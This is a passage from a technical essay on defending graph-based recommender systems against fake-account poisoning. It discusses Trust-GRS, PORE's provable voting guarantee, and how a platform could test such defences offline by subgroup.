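Some defences reduce the influence of suspicious accounts during training instead of deleting them. Mu, Liu and colleagues found in *Trust-GRS* that graph-based recommenders learn to fit fake accounts' data faster than genuine users' data. Their method takes the users with the lowest error early in training, looks for items that many of them share, and treats those items as probable targets. It then uses the proportion of suspicious items in each user's history to estimate how likely that user is to be fake. Suspicious users and items contribute less to their neighbours' vectors.

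Trust-GRS is gentler than deleting data. When Mu and colleagues removed the data with the lowest error, promoted items still appeared in some recommendations, and accuracy fell by up to 41 per cent. With Trust-GRS, the hit ratio of promoted items in lists of 50 fell to zero in all 12 attacks and on all three datasets.

Most of the attacks had achieved little even without a defence, so a hit ratio of zero is not strong evidence that a defence works. On MovieLens and Douban, the hit ratio without a defence was mostly about 0.002. An item with genuine fans should also keep some recommendations after the operator neutralises an attack, so a defence should be judged by how close it brings the item's hit ratio to its level before the attack. If a defence simply suppressed any item that fake accounts promoted, a seller could harm a rival by promoting the rival's product with obvious fake accounts.

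The default attack size was 5 per cent fake users, and the method works only if many of them share the same targets. With one fake account, the users with the lowest early error would be almost entirely genuine, and the items they share would just be items they like. The tests also used no friendship data.

### A guarantee from voting

Detectors can fail when attackers change their methods. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead proves limits on how much any set of fake ratings can change recommendations. The method trains many recommender models, each on a random sample of users, and gives each user the items recommended by the most models. A fake account can influence only the models whose samples include it.

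Smaller samples are safer because they are less likely to include a fake account. With 1,000 genuine users and ten fake ones, about 65 per cent of samples of 100 users contain at least one fake account, compared with 18 per cent of samples of 20. However, models trained on smaller samples have less data to learn from.

PORE guarantees that at least *r* of the *N* items recommended to a user will come from a given set, however the fake accounts rate. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and each fake account rates every item. Jia and colleagues present PORE as a defence against attacks that make recommendations worse in general. On MovieLens data without an attack, it was about as accurate as an ordinary recommender trained on all the ratings.

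The theorem can also cover one chosen item, although they did not test this use. Let the set contain every film except the new one. If all *N* recommendations must come from that set, the new film cannot be on the list. A sufficient condition is

$$p_{(N)}>p_t+\sigma,\qquad \sigma=\frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}-\frac{s}{n}.$$

Here *s* is the number of users per sample, *n* is the number of genuine users and *e* is the number of fake accounts. $p_t$ is the share of models that recommend the new film to Ana when there is no attack, and $p_{(N)}$ is the same share for the *N*th most recommended of the other films. The margin σ allows for the worst case, in which every model that includes both Ana and a fake account recommends the new film.

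Suppose there are 1,000 genuine users, and each model uses a sample of 100. Ana is in a tenth of the samples, and only those models recommend anything to her. If 4 per cent of all models recommend the last film on her list and 2 per cent recommend the new film, the gap is 2 points. With one fake account, the margin is 1.1 points, which is smaller than the gap, so the new film provably stays off her list. With two, the margin is 2.3 points, which exceeds the gap, so the guarantee no longer holds, although an attack might still fail.

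A site cannot in practice train a model on every possible sample, so Jia and colleagues train a limited number of models and use statistical bounds on the votes. This leaves a small chance, set in advance, that a guarantee is wrong. The calculation also requires clean ratings, because if the producer's account is already in the data, the votes for his film already include that account's effect.

The proof as it stands does not cover fake links, because it assumes that an attack only adds rows of ratings and leaves genuine users' data unchanged. A fake friendship also changes the friend list of a genuine user such as Ana. The proof should extend to links if each model ignores friendships with anyone outside its sample, because a sample without the fake account would then contain none of its links.

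Sampling a tenth of the users would also remove most genuine friendships. Someone with 13 friends, the Douban average, would keep about 1.3 of them, and most people on the sparser FilmTrust network would keep none. The guarantee would then protect a recommender that makes little use of friendships, so the operator should compare it with one that ignores friendships entirely.

### A test that a platform could run

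A platform can compare these defences before a real attack by copying its data into an offline system, adding fake accounts with known ratings and links, and retraining the recommender with and without each defence. Since the platform knows which accounts are fake, it can count the fake accounts each defence misses and the real ones it wrongly flags. It can also test attacks planned with knowledge of the defence, because a detector that finds only familiar patterns may otherwise look safer than it is.

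The main result should be the attack success rate in each target group, minus the rate in the same group without an attack. Shams and Leith measured effects separately for each cluster of users, and the same approach works for circles of friends. The groups should include people with many ratings and people with few, and both dense and loose circles. If a defence cuts the average success rate from 30 to 15 per cent, it might have halved the risk for everyone, or stopped every attack on experienced users and none on newcomers.

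System-wide accuracy is still worth recording, but as a measure of the harm done by the defence. In one MovieLens test, Swarup and colleagues report that an attack lowered a standard accuracy score from 0.224 to 0.170, and that filtering with TH-GNN restored it to 0.219. This recovery is useful, but the remaining loss of 0.005 could be a tiny loss for everyone or a large one for a few people. The operator should also report how many genuine friendships the defence removes or weakens, and how prediction errors change for users with fewer than five ratings.

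The number of groups tested also matters. If an attack fails in all of 20 randomly chosen groups, it could still succeed in up to 14 per cent of all groups, at 95 per cent confidence. If it fails in all of 300, the upper limit falls to 1 per cent.
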